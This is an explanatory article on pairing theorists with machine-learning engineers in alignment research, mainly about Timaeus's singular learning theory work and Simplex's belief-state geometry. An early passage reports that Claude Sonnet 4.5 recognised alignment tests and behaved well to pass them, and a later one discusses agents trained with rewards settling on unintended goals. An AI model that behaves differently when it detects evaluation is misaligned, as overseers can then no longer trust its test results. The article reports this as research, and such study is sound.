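# Pairing Domain Theorists with Machine-Learning Engineers in AI Alignment Research

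## The expertise dispute and the proposal to pair people

People who work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about which expertise it needs most. Some think the field is short of ideas and that mathematicians, physicists, neuroscientists, economists or philosophers could supply them. Others think that only someone who builds and experiments on real models can tell a useful idea from an empty one. One proposal is pairing, which means any arrangement that puts a domain theorist and a machine-learning engineer on the same research question.

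Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave the short definition of alignment in an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving added that the definition leaves open which humans it refers to, on what topics, and what "want" means. None of these is obviously an engineering question, which is one reason for the dispute.

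### Networks, loss and activations

The systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text as numbers and puts out a probability for every word that might come next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out random. Training changes them a little at a time to make the loss smaller. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model performs on its data. For a language model with weights w and a text of n words x₁, …, xₙ, the usual loss is

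L(w) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

The loss, L, is small when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower L, makes the change, and repeats this many times. Developers usually add further rounds of training that reward answers people prefer, which also change the weights in small steps towards a better score.

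Engineers choose a network's training data, loss function and architecture rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and training then sets the weights. Two networks can reach the same loss and still behave differently on inputs unlike their training data, so a low loss is weak evidence about how a model will act in a new situation.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They study the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the numbers it computes anew for each input.

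*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from 2025. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction v in the activations that went with awareness of being tested. They then subtracted that direction while the model ran, replacing activations h with h − αv for some strength α, and the rate rose to about 8%. Something else that v carried might have caused the rise. The DeepMind team doubts this, but lists it as a possibility to check.

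### Two views of what the field lacks

Irving argues for bringing in outsiders because so little alignment research has been done. He estimates the total at a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches, and infers that a new angle is more likely to change the field than it would be in a mature one. He cites theoretical computer science, where a single idea has sometimes made a problem that looked hopeless easy to solve. Public-key cryptography, for example, grew out of the realisation that some operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. Irving thinks that complexity theorists, economists, physicists or cognitive scientists may see structure in alignment that current researchers are missing. His institute, the AI Security Institute, acted on this belief when it chose 60 projects for the first round of its Alignment Project, in fields that include mathematics,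 learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

Outsiders can also point out problems that machine-learning researchers had not treated as problems. Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell made an early version of this argument in OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019). Many alignment methods train a model on human judgements, so their success depends on the psychology of human rationality, emotion and bias, which a machine-learning degree does not teach. Philosophers make a similar case about interpretability. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that philosophy and cognitive science can supply foundations for it, particularly for interpreting a system's internals in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) tries to show how philosophical work would help with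 three open research questions in the field. This case has some merit, because an engineer who builds a detector for a model's "goals" has already taken a position on what a goal is, even if nobody on the project has thought about it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, goes much further. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, he compares most of the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. He attributes this to selection. Newcomers who take up hard problems, he argues, tend to leave when they correctly see that they are getting nowhere, while those who take up easier problems produce results and keep their funding. Over time the field fills with people working on easier problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics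 postdoc, because in his experience physicists who grasp the hard parts see somewhere to start.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field works this way, and his evidence about physicists is mainly his impression of the people he has met. A critic who reviewed the post a year later replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to problems that people can solve. Wentworth's remedy also fits poorly with pairing, because he wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field so that they do not pick up its habits.

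Others worry that purely theoretical work gets too little feedback from observation. In *Alignment needs empirical evidence*, Beren Millidge (2022) argues that fields have historically made almost no progress without a constant stream of new observations, and expects alignment by pure reasoning to fail in the same way. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, thinks the vast majority of the technical work that would reduce the risk of an AI takeover is empirical, and says she is sceptical of most of the theoretical alignment research she has seen. Some employers hire accordingly. The Center for AI Safety, for example, says in its *Research Engineer* advertisement that applicants with mainly theoretical backgrounds "are generally not a strong fit".

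The most detailed evidence for this view comes from specialists describing their own mistake. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will match a recognisable concept. They judged progress by how accurately the tool could reconstruct the original activations while using few items. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more from tests on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that detectors built on the tool would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this proved mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 episode, too, sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction from one pair of prompts. The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", an objective test on a current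 model that stands in for the real goal, and tries to learn within about two weeks whether a line of work is promising.

The DeepMind researchers were experts in machine learning with access to frontier models, and they still drifted. Their experience is good evidence that research needs tests on real models, but much weaker evidence that people from other disciplines have little to offer. Still, a theorist with nobody to run the tests is presumably in a worse position than DeepMind was.

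Some theorists share the worry. Dmitry Vaintrob is a mathematician at PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, he wrote that several theoretical projects close to fields he knows were at best an excuse to fund a scientist's existing hobbyhorse and at worst word salad that no funder had the background to recognise. He thinks even good theorists fall into "elegance traps", extending a programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas. But he thinks a serious understanding of AI will need more theory, and he complains that wary empiricists dismiss even modest improvements to known techniques as too theoretical.

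Much of the disagreement depends on what future systems will be like. DeepMind's team expects the first dangerous ones to be fairly similar to current language models, and grants that anyone who expects something wildly different has less reason to value its work. Irving describes two possible worlds and says nobody knows which is real. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what its designers specified and what they meant, so partial solutions give false comfort and the field needs a far deeper theory of intelligence. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour can be steered the rest of the way, and an engineering mindset can solve most of the problem.

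People also disagree about how quickly a good idea proves useful. One reader objected to DeepMind's approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, let alone what use they would have within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a specific task in mind, but it thinks too many already do.

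### What each kind of researcher does

A domain theorist is a researcher trained mainly in another field or in pure theory who applies concepts or mathematics from that training to alignment. An ML engineer is someone who can build, train, modify and measure models at the scale a project needs. Many organisations call this role "research engineer".

Theorists spend most of the week reasoning and writing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, describes theoretical safety work as proving theorems, developing mathematical frameworks and thinking about how future systems might behave. Often the aim is to find a property that a safe system should have, then find an algorithm that has it or a way to check for it. A theorist from an experimental science may instead spend the week running studies with human subjects. In 2022, DeepMind advertised for cognitive scientists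 to design experiments on how people judge AI output. Applicants didn't need machine-learning experience, only a willingness to work with people who had it.

The theorist usually lacks the means to find out whether the assumptions hold. Irving gives the example of a learning theorist who studies Bayesian inference, the ideal way to update beliefs on evidence, while engineers use training methods that only approximate it. Determining whether a theorem about the ideal carries over to the network takes code, computing power and a sense of what goes wrong in training.

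The engineer's week is quite different. Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment, advertised in January 2026 for research engineers to build and maintain its software and to scale experiments to models of around 100 billion parameters (weights). The engineers meet the rest of the team weekly to plan tasks. Research scientists at Timaeus also run experiments, on systems ranging from toys with a few hundred parameters to models with tens of billions, and they keep a detailed log and write up the results. Timaeus did not require in-depth knowledge of the theory for any of these jobs. A new engineer can therefore run experiments well without being able to say which experiment would count against the theory.

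Job titles don't clearly separate theorists from engineers. DeepMind's 2022 post says that engineers can and do propose and lead projects. Some researchers also have both skills, and Simplex's *Senior Research Scientist* advertisement asks for applicants who can handle rigorous mathematics and also run experiments on real models themselves. Such researchers are the main alternative to pairing, since they don't need to coordinate with a partner, but they are scarce because each half of the training takes years.

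For a time, engineers seemed scarcer than theorists. Andy Jones, then at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that a shortage of engineers was the bottleneck in the company's safety work, and that other safety organisations had told him the same. His explanation began with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, which did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. He wrote that anyone who could write a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library should expect the leading safety labs to want to interview them that day.

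Jones's post is best read as a record of demand in 2021. By 2024 that demand had changed slightly. MATS, a programme that matches new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people across the field. yams, Carson Jones and colleagues reported that most organisations wanted "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from each one. Few were looking for "Connectors", who link theory to experiment and start new lines of research. One interviewee remarked that plenty of "idea guys" did not have very good ideas. When MATS Research ran 23 more interviews at the end of 2025, the main shortage was of senior researchers able to supervise others. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would take over more of the routine experimental work. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*,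 likewise argues that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human help, are removing execution as the bottleneck.

### Four ways to arrange a pair

Arrangements for pairing differ in who employs whom and in who sets the direction of the research.

- In a mixed team, one organisation employs both the theorist and the engineer, and a research lead inside it sets the direction.
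- A visiting or grant-funded academic stays on a university's payroll and pursues a question of their own within the funder's programme, with outside help that can include, at the AI Security Institute, computing power and an alignment researcher to consult.
- A fellow joins a programme for a few months and works with a mentor from the field, usually on a question that fits the mentor's research.
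- Engineers hired or lent to a theorist work for a company, a funder or the theorist's own project and build what the theorist has proposed, an approach that *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a 2025 survey of the field, describes as "working with theorists who could use engineers".

In principle, pairing gives one side of the dispute the new ideas it asks for and the other a test of those ideas on real models. But explaining, scheduling and agreeing take time, and working across two people can introduce errors. A good result from a pair does not show that the pairing was responsible, because the theorist might have reached it by learning to code, or the engineer by reading the mathematics. Evaluating the proposal therefore means comparing the pair's results with what the theorist alone, the engineer alone, or one person with both skills would have done.

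## Timaeus: turning a theorem about learning into a measurement

Timaeus began in October 2023 as a small non-profit that worked alongside a university group, and has since become a mixed team. Its research programme came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne who specialises in algebraic geometry and mathematical logic. Murfet's group studied singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded to describe how an ideal statistical learner chooses among solutions. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, was precisely defined. But Timaeus wrote in its first progress report, in February 2024, that it had been unclear at the start whether anyone could estimate λ on networks of a useful size, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models.

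### What the theorem says

Singular learning theory is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not choose a single setting of a network's weights. It spreads probability over every possible setting and, as examples arrive, shifts that probability towards the settings that fit them. To find out how much probability a region U of settings has attracted after n examples, theorists calculate its free energy,

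F = −log ∫_U exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where L(w) is the average loss on the examples and φ(w) is the probability the learner gave each setting before it saw any data. A region with low F holds a lot of probability. Watanabe proved that if the region surrounds a solution w* and n is large, then, leaving out smaller terms,

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

So a solution can do well in two ways, by having a low loss or by having a low λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain λ using V(ε), the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A low λ means many nearby settings remain acceptable even when ε is very small. It also means the solution takes less information to write down, since λ is approximately the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

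In the textbook case, where any small change to the weights increases the loss, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are different because many changes to their weights have no effect. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², raising the weight u and lowering the weight v by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The model has two weights, but λ is 1/2 rather than 1. Mathematicians call such a solution degenerate.

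The formula predicts that learning can happen in stages. Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and solution B has λ = 30, but B's loss is 0.02 lower. B overtakes A when n/log n exceeds 20/0.02 = 1,000, which happens at about 9,100 examples. Before then, A is more probable because it is simpler, even though it is less accurate. Probability depends exponentially on F, so the switch can be abrupt.

In practice, developers train a network by adjusting a single setting of its weights, and nobody has proved how that process relates to Watanabe's theorem. Timaeus uses the theorem to make predictions, then checks them on networks that engineers have trained normally.

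### The estimator, and a case with a known answer

Nobody can calculate the integral for a real network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by moving the weights around near w* and recording how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

E denotes the average over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The second term in the exponent pulls the samples back towards w*, and γ sets how strongly.

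A network with a single weight and loss L(w) = w^(2k) shows that the formula works. The best setting is w* = 0. Settings with loss below ε lie between −ε^(1/(2k)) and ε^(1/(2k)), an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/(2k)), so the true λ is 1/(2k). For the estimator, ignore the pull for now and write t for nβ. The total weight of the sampling distribution is

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−t·w^(2k)) dw = C·t^(−1/(2k))

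where C does not depend on t. The average loss is the derivative of −log Z(t) with respect to t, which is 1/(2kt). Multiplying by t gives λ̂ = 1/(2k), exactly the right answer for any n. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, whose flatter bottom leaves more room to move. Multiplying the loss by a constant makes the valley steeper or shallower but leaves λ the same.

The pull lowers the estimate slightly when γ is small. For L = w², the estimate becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ). With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so a γ of 100 gives 0.48, which is close to the correct value of 0.5. A γ of about 2,170 gives 0.25, the same value as for the quartic valley. The theorem doesn't give a value for γ, so someone has to choose it.

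### Who did what

The theorists supplied both the quantity to measure and a way to catch bad measurements. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out the true learning coefficients of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between their layers. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with Aoyagi's values and found close agreement in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for most other networks, so with ResNet18, an image classifier, they could only compare training runs with one another. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave a lower λ̂ and better accuracy on new images. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish them.

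The engineering problem was to draw the samples. Standard sampling methods go through the whole dataset at every step, which takes far too much computation. Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training. Each step uses a small batch of data to move the weights slightly towards lower loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. This takes about as much computation as a training step.

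Larger models brought problems with memory, the number of samples and tuning. In a report from early 2025, Timaeus says that sampling needs more memory than training, but that the usual ways of splitting a model or its data across machines keep this manageable. Its staff had feared that larger models would need far more samples, but a few hundred, from a handful of separate runs, often gave consistent results. No theorem had predicted this, and Timaeus calls it a remarkable empirical fact. For tuning, the engineers borrowed a technique from standard training software that adapts the step size for each weight. With these changes they applied the method to models with billions of parameters.

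Other users still found the sampler a nuisance to tune. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.003, two strengths of pull, and runs of 400 to 2,000 steps, because the sampler had to be tuned to stay numerically stable.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest record of who did what. Murfet had the original idea of dividing training into stages by watching λ̂, and coordinated the project. Jesse Hoogland and George Wang, both of Timaeus, each led the coding and experiments for one of the two models. Susan Wei, a statistician at Monash University, advised on the assumptions behind the estimator. According to that record, all the authors regularly discussed all aspects of the method, so the theorists did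 not simply hand over a specification.

The estimator is weaker evidence for the value of Timaeus as an organisation, because the paper introducing it appeared in August 2023, two months before Timaeus was announced. Lau and Murfet were in Melbourne's mathematics school, and Furman and Wang listed Timaeus as their affiliation in a later version. An informal collaboration was enough to produce the method and test it on networks with known answers. Timaeus mostly added the scaling and a steady run of experiments.

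Timaeus started with four people and $145,000. By February 2024 it had six people and said its main shortage was senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. By early 2025 it had eight people, plans for up to twelve, and about $2.5 million for the year. Hoogland, its executive director, had co-founded a health-technology company and worked as a research assistant in an AI safety lab at Cambridge. A mathematician later joined the work through a fellowship for researchers from other fields. Timaeus advertised for a research engineer in August 2025, before the January 2026 posts. The 2026 release of its sampling software lists ten authors, including Hoogland and Wang but not Murfet.

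### Stages, specialised parts and a temporary solution

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a network with about 50,000 that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples. They estimated λ throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the networks between those boundaries.

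In the first 900 training steps, the language model learned which word tends to follow which. Between 900 and 6,500 steps, it learned common short phrases and began to use the position of words in the text. Between 6,500 and 17,000 steps, it formed an induction circuit, a pair of connected parts that continue a pattern seen earlier. If "Daniel Murfet" has appeared in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Murfet" when "Daniel" appears again. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage. They found similar boundaries between stages when they repeated the training from different random starts.

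The match between the λ̂ curve and independently measured changes is good evidence that the estimator measures something real. But λ̂ also fell during some stages, including between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and the standard view that learning moves from simple to complex solutions does not explain this. The paper describes its results as two case studies and says that a causal link between λ and the changes still needs to be established.

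A single estimate of λ for a whole network doesn't show which part changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used the same kind of two-layer language model but estimated λ for individual attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to the current one. They did this by freezing all the weights outside the head being measured. The heads' curves started out alike and then separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' jobs, which they had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many phrases had high estimates, while those that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, had low ones.

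The researchers could also change the data used in the estimate. Two induction heads had almost the same λ̂ on general text, but one had a much higher λ̂ on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most, and the code-sensitive head did matter more for punctuation and other structural patterns. The method also led them to a previously unidentified circuit for predicting longer phrases. They warn that the true λ of a transformer is unknown, and they trust the order of the estimates more than the exact values.

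The next experiment comes closest to testing the trade-off in Watanabe's formula. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next output in a series of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule, drawn from a fixed set. A network could learn ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule, or memorise the set and work out which rule was in use. Networks memorised the set when it was small and learned the general method when it was large. At intermediate sizes, they learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation, an effect known as "transient ridge".

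The formula can explain this because memorisation achieves a lower loss on the training rules but has a higher λ, and the estimates of λ rose with the number of rules. With an intermediate number of rules, the lower loss outweighs the extra complexity only after more training. A safety test run halfway through training may therefore detect a strategy that the network later stops using.

### Using the samples to change a model

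In 2025 and 2026 the researchers found a second use for the samples. A susceptibility measures how some property of a model would respond if one training example counted for more. For a property φ and an example z with loss ℓ_z, it is

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ_z(w) − L(w)]

Cov is the covariance over weights sampled near the trained model. If the sampled weights that do unusually well on z also tend to have a high φ, then giving z more weight should raise φ. Physicists use the same relationship to predict, from a material's natural fluctuations, how it will respond to a magnetic field. The theorists took the mathematics from physics, and the engineers had already built the sampler it ran on.

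In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues grouped pieces of text by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They found 510 groups with a recognisable meaning, and 50.8% of them matched concepts that sparse autoencoders had found. The groups stayed coherent when measured in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reversed the calculation, choosing the change they wanted in a model and solving for the training data that should produce it. By reweighting the data, they made the induction circuit in a small language model form earlier or later, and in a bracket-balancing task they chose which of two algorithms the network learned.

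In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a practical problem. Wang and Murfet had by then moved to an organisation called Resolution. The researchers worked on a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Their model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, had learned from human preferences to favour long and heavily formatted answers. They estimated susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs of answers, calculated a new weight for each pair and retrained the model.

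On the benchmark's hard questions, where the worse answer has the fancier style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs. Where style and quality agreed, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. A rival method that needs no retraining gained up to 13.2 points on the hard questions, so the 14.2-point gain is competitive but not a large advance. The gain was also uneven, at 36 points on chat and almost zero on code. The target and the test came from the same benchmark, which probably inflates the result. On another benchmark, which the team had consulted when choosing its settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

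The most interesting result may be a failure, a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on easy questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The researchers suspected a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed by experiment that these pairs caused much of the drop. They could trace it to particular data because every pair has its own weight. The weights they had calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

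### The extension to reinforcement learning

Watanabe's theorem assumes that a learner predicts data. Many AI agents instead learn from rewards, and their actions determine what data they see. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free-energy formula for this setting. It replaces loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could get. The proof covers environments where actions have predictable effects, and some others in which no run can beat the best expected reward.

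They tested it on agents trained to act as a mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In many of the training rounds, the cheese was in the top-left corner. The agents first moved up or left at random. Later they headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally they went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 agents, the average λ̂ in these three phases was 28, 126 and 329, and regret fell each time λ̂ jumped.

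Had training ended in the middle phase, the result would have been an agent that goes to the corner when its designer wanted it to find cheese. Elliott and colleagues draw a general argument from this. If the policy a designer wants has regret lower by δG but a learning coefficient higher by δλ, an ideal learner still prefers the unwanted policy as long as

δλ > (n/log n)·δG

Training that stops slightly short of the best policy could therefore leave a system with a quite different goal, and good scores might not reveal it. The paper suggests that the same could happen with policies that gather resources, if gathering resources is simpler to represent than many separate strategies. This suggestion is speculative, since the grid contains nothing like resource gathering. The paper also says that the relationship between the ideal learner and ordinary training is still to be worked out.

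### Objections

When Timaeus launched, it said the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody had shown that phase transitions, the sudden switches the theory predicts, were common in neural networks, or that detecting them would help with alignment. One reader added that a sudden drop in loss doesn't need Watanabe's explanation, because several parts of a network that depend on each other can produce the same curve. The reply conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions outside toy networks, and proposed looking for them by comparing λ̂ before and after a change. Four months later, Timaeus had weakened its claim. The changes in its small transformers were not necessarily fast, so it began to call them developmental stages, and it no longer expected all structure to form that way.

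The doubt about alignment is harder to answer. In early 2025 Timaeus said that its experiments supported the theory as a science of deep learning but had not shown that it would make AI safer. Timaeus argues that today's alignment methods work by choosing training data, and that nobody knows how the data produce a model's internal workings. A theory that links the two should eventually help developers choose data more reliably. The reward-model study gives this argument some support, since it began with a desired change in behaviour and ended with a new set of weights on the data. But the work took three years to get from the estimator to that study, and it would probably have stopped long before then under the two-week standard of DeepMind's interpretability team.

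The most serious technical challenge came from outside in November 2026, in Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They tested Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on a task that required it to close brackets correctly. They ranked its 144 components by how much the predictions changed when each was switched off, and again by their λ estimates. At the end of training, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16.

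They also found that the standard sampler, at its usual settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and altered the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer usefully close to w*. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull, which is the same problem as in the one-weight example above. Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples inside a region where the predictions barely changed. In that region, at the setting they checked, everything beyond ordinary curvature typically contributed about 0.03% of the estimate.

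This matters because researchers could already measure curvature without singular learning theory. The theory is supposed to add a way to distinguish w⁴ from w², and that difference hardly showed in this test. However, the test covers only one model and one artificial task. Hoogland and colleagues had compared λ̂ with curvature measures in their small regression network and found that the curvature measures did not show the clear stage boundaries. The small-model results still stand, but it is less certain what the estimates on large models measure.

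Ji, Wang and Sun, who work in a computer science department, learned the theory from published papers, extended the mathematics and ran the experiments themselves. This suggests that machine-learning researchers can do this work without a specialist in singular learning theory on the team. But they had three years of papers to build on, and they probably would not have asked the question if Murfet's group had not already brought λ to neural networks.

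### What Timaeus promised and what it published

In its early 2025 report, Timaeus described two projects with the UK AI Security Institute and planned to complete the initial work on both by April. The first, "singular psychometrics", aimed to determine whether a model passes a test by memorising answers or by using a method that generalises. The second aimed to determine how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy its weights out of a data centre. The report also set goals for Timaeus' other research. Its *Latest News*, a list of publications up to January 2026, and the later papers show what followed.

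| Plan in early 2025 | Published result |
|---|---|
| A paper on susceptibilities, around April 2025 | Appeared on 25 April 2025 |
| Compression and weight theft, by April 2025 | A paper on compressibility in October 2025, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Singular psychometrics, by April 2025 | No paper under that name by January 2026 |
| Methods working on tens of billions of parameters during 2025 | Susceptibilities on a 9-billion-parameter model in September 2026, with the resulting data weights reused on a 27-billion-parameter one |
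| Concrete safety improvements to frontier models within 6 to 12 months | Less style bias in a 9-billion-parameter open model in September 2026 |

The missing psychometrics result does not prove that the project failed, because the institute may have received work that never became a paper. The compressibility paper delivers the theoretical part of the other project about six months late. The report also proposed using the theory to predict how easily attackers could jailbreak a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, but no paper title on the list mentions either.

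## Interpretability teams of mixed background: Simplex and Anthropic

Simplex, like Timaeus, is a small research organisation that has built its programme around a single theory, which in Simplex's case comes from physics. Anthropic's interpretability team works inside a company that trains frontier models, so it can run experiments on models whose internals outsiders cannot access. The team draws on many fields and has no founding theory.

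### A physicist, a neuroscientist and a theory of prediction

Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded Simplex in 2024. According to MATS, where both are mentors, Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering, and Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and more than a decade of experience in experimental and computational neuroscience.

Riechers had worked on computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. They wanted to know what an observer must track to predict as well as possible. Suppose a process with several hidden states produces a stream of symbols, and an observer knows how the process works but sees only the symbols. The observer predicts best by keeping a probability for each hidden state and revising those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every symbol. This set of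 probabilities is the observer's belief state.

Take a process with two hidden states, A and B. In state A it emits "1" with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.3. Otherwise it emits "0". After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a "1" raises the probability of A to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

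The process may then have switched, so the belief in A going into the next symbol is

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682

The observer now expects another "1" with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3, or about 0.641. If a "0" comes instead, belief in A falls to 0.404. If the "0" had come first and the "1" second, belief in A would be 0.505. A predictor that only counted ones would treat these two histories as the same and predict less well.

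One formula covers both steps, for any number of hidden states:

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ𝟏)

Here η is the list of probabilities before the symbol x and η′ is the list afterwards. For each pair of states, the table Tₓ gives the probability that the process emits x and moves from the first state to the second. Multiplying by 𝟏, a column of ones, adds up the entries of ηTₓ, which gives the probability of seeing x. In the example, ηTₓ for a "1" is (0.375, 0.175). The entries add up to 0.55, and dividing each by 0.55 gives 0.682 and 0.318 again.

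A belief about two possible states can be plotted as a point on a line, and a belief about three as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Mathematicians call the triangle and its higher-dimensional equivalents simplexes. Anyone who knows the process can calculate every belief an ideal observer could reach and draw the whole pattern of points before training a network.

### The fractal in the activations

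Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and emits three symbols. The possible beliefs about the hidden state form a triangle, and each symbol maps the whole triangle into a smaller part of itself. Repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers predicted that a network trained to predict the symbols would hold this fractal in its activations.

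They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol from the ones before it. The training data never included the hidden states. They then recorded the 64 activations in the final layer for every position in every possible input, and fitted

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of activations, b is the correct belief, and W and c are the numbers that make the squared error smallest. A fit like this can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but cannot bend it. The flattened cloud reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

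Because the fit used 64 numbers, it might have forced the activations into the expected shape. To check, Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief went with which input, and the fit put every point at the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The pattern also appeared gradually during training, and the error of the fit fell along with the network's loss.

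In Mess3, however, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities have much the same geometry, so a network that had learned only the probabilities might show the fractal too. The second process, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-symbol prediction, so the two geometries differ. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

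For this process, though, the pattern did not appear in any single layer. Shai and colleagues found it only when they joined the activations of all the layers. Their theory allows for this, because a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol before it reaches the final layer. But the theory does not predict where the beliefs will be, so the experimenter has some freedom in where to look.

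The theory also doesn't require the representation to be linear. Rick Goldstein, a participant in a June 2024 hackathon that Simplex helped to host, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Experiments showed that ordinary training does produce one. Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs are present in the network, but did not test whether it uses them to carry out Bayesian updates.

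### From three symbols to a language model

The 2024 processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Nobody can write down the hidden process behind human text, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the activations. A full set of beliefs would also need more dimensions than the network has.

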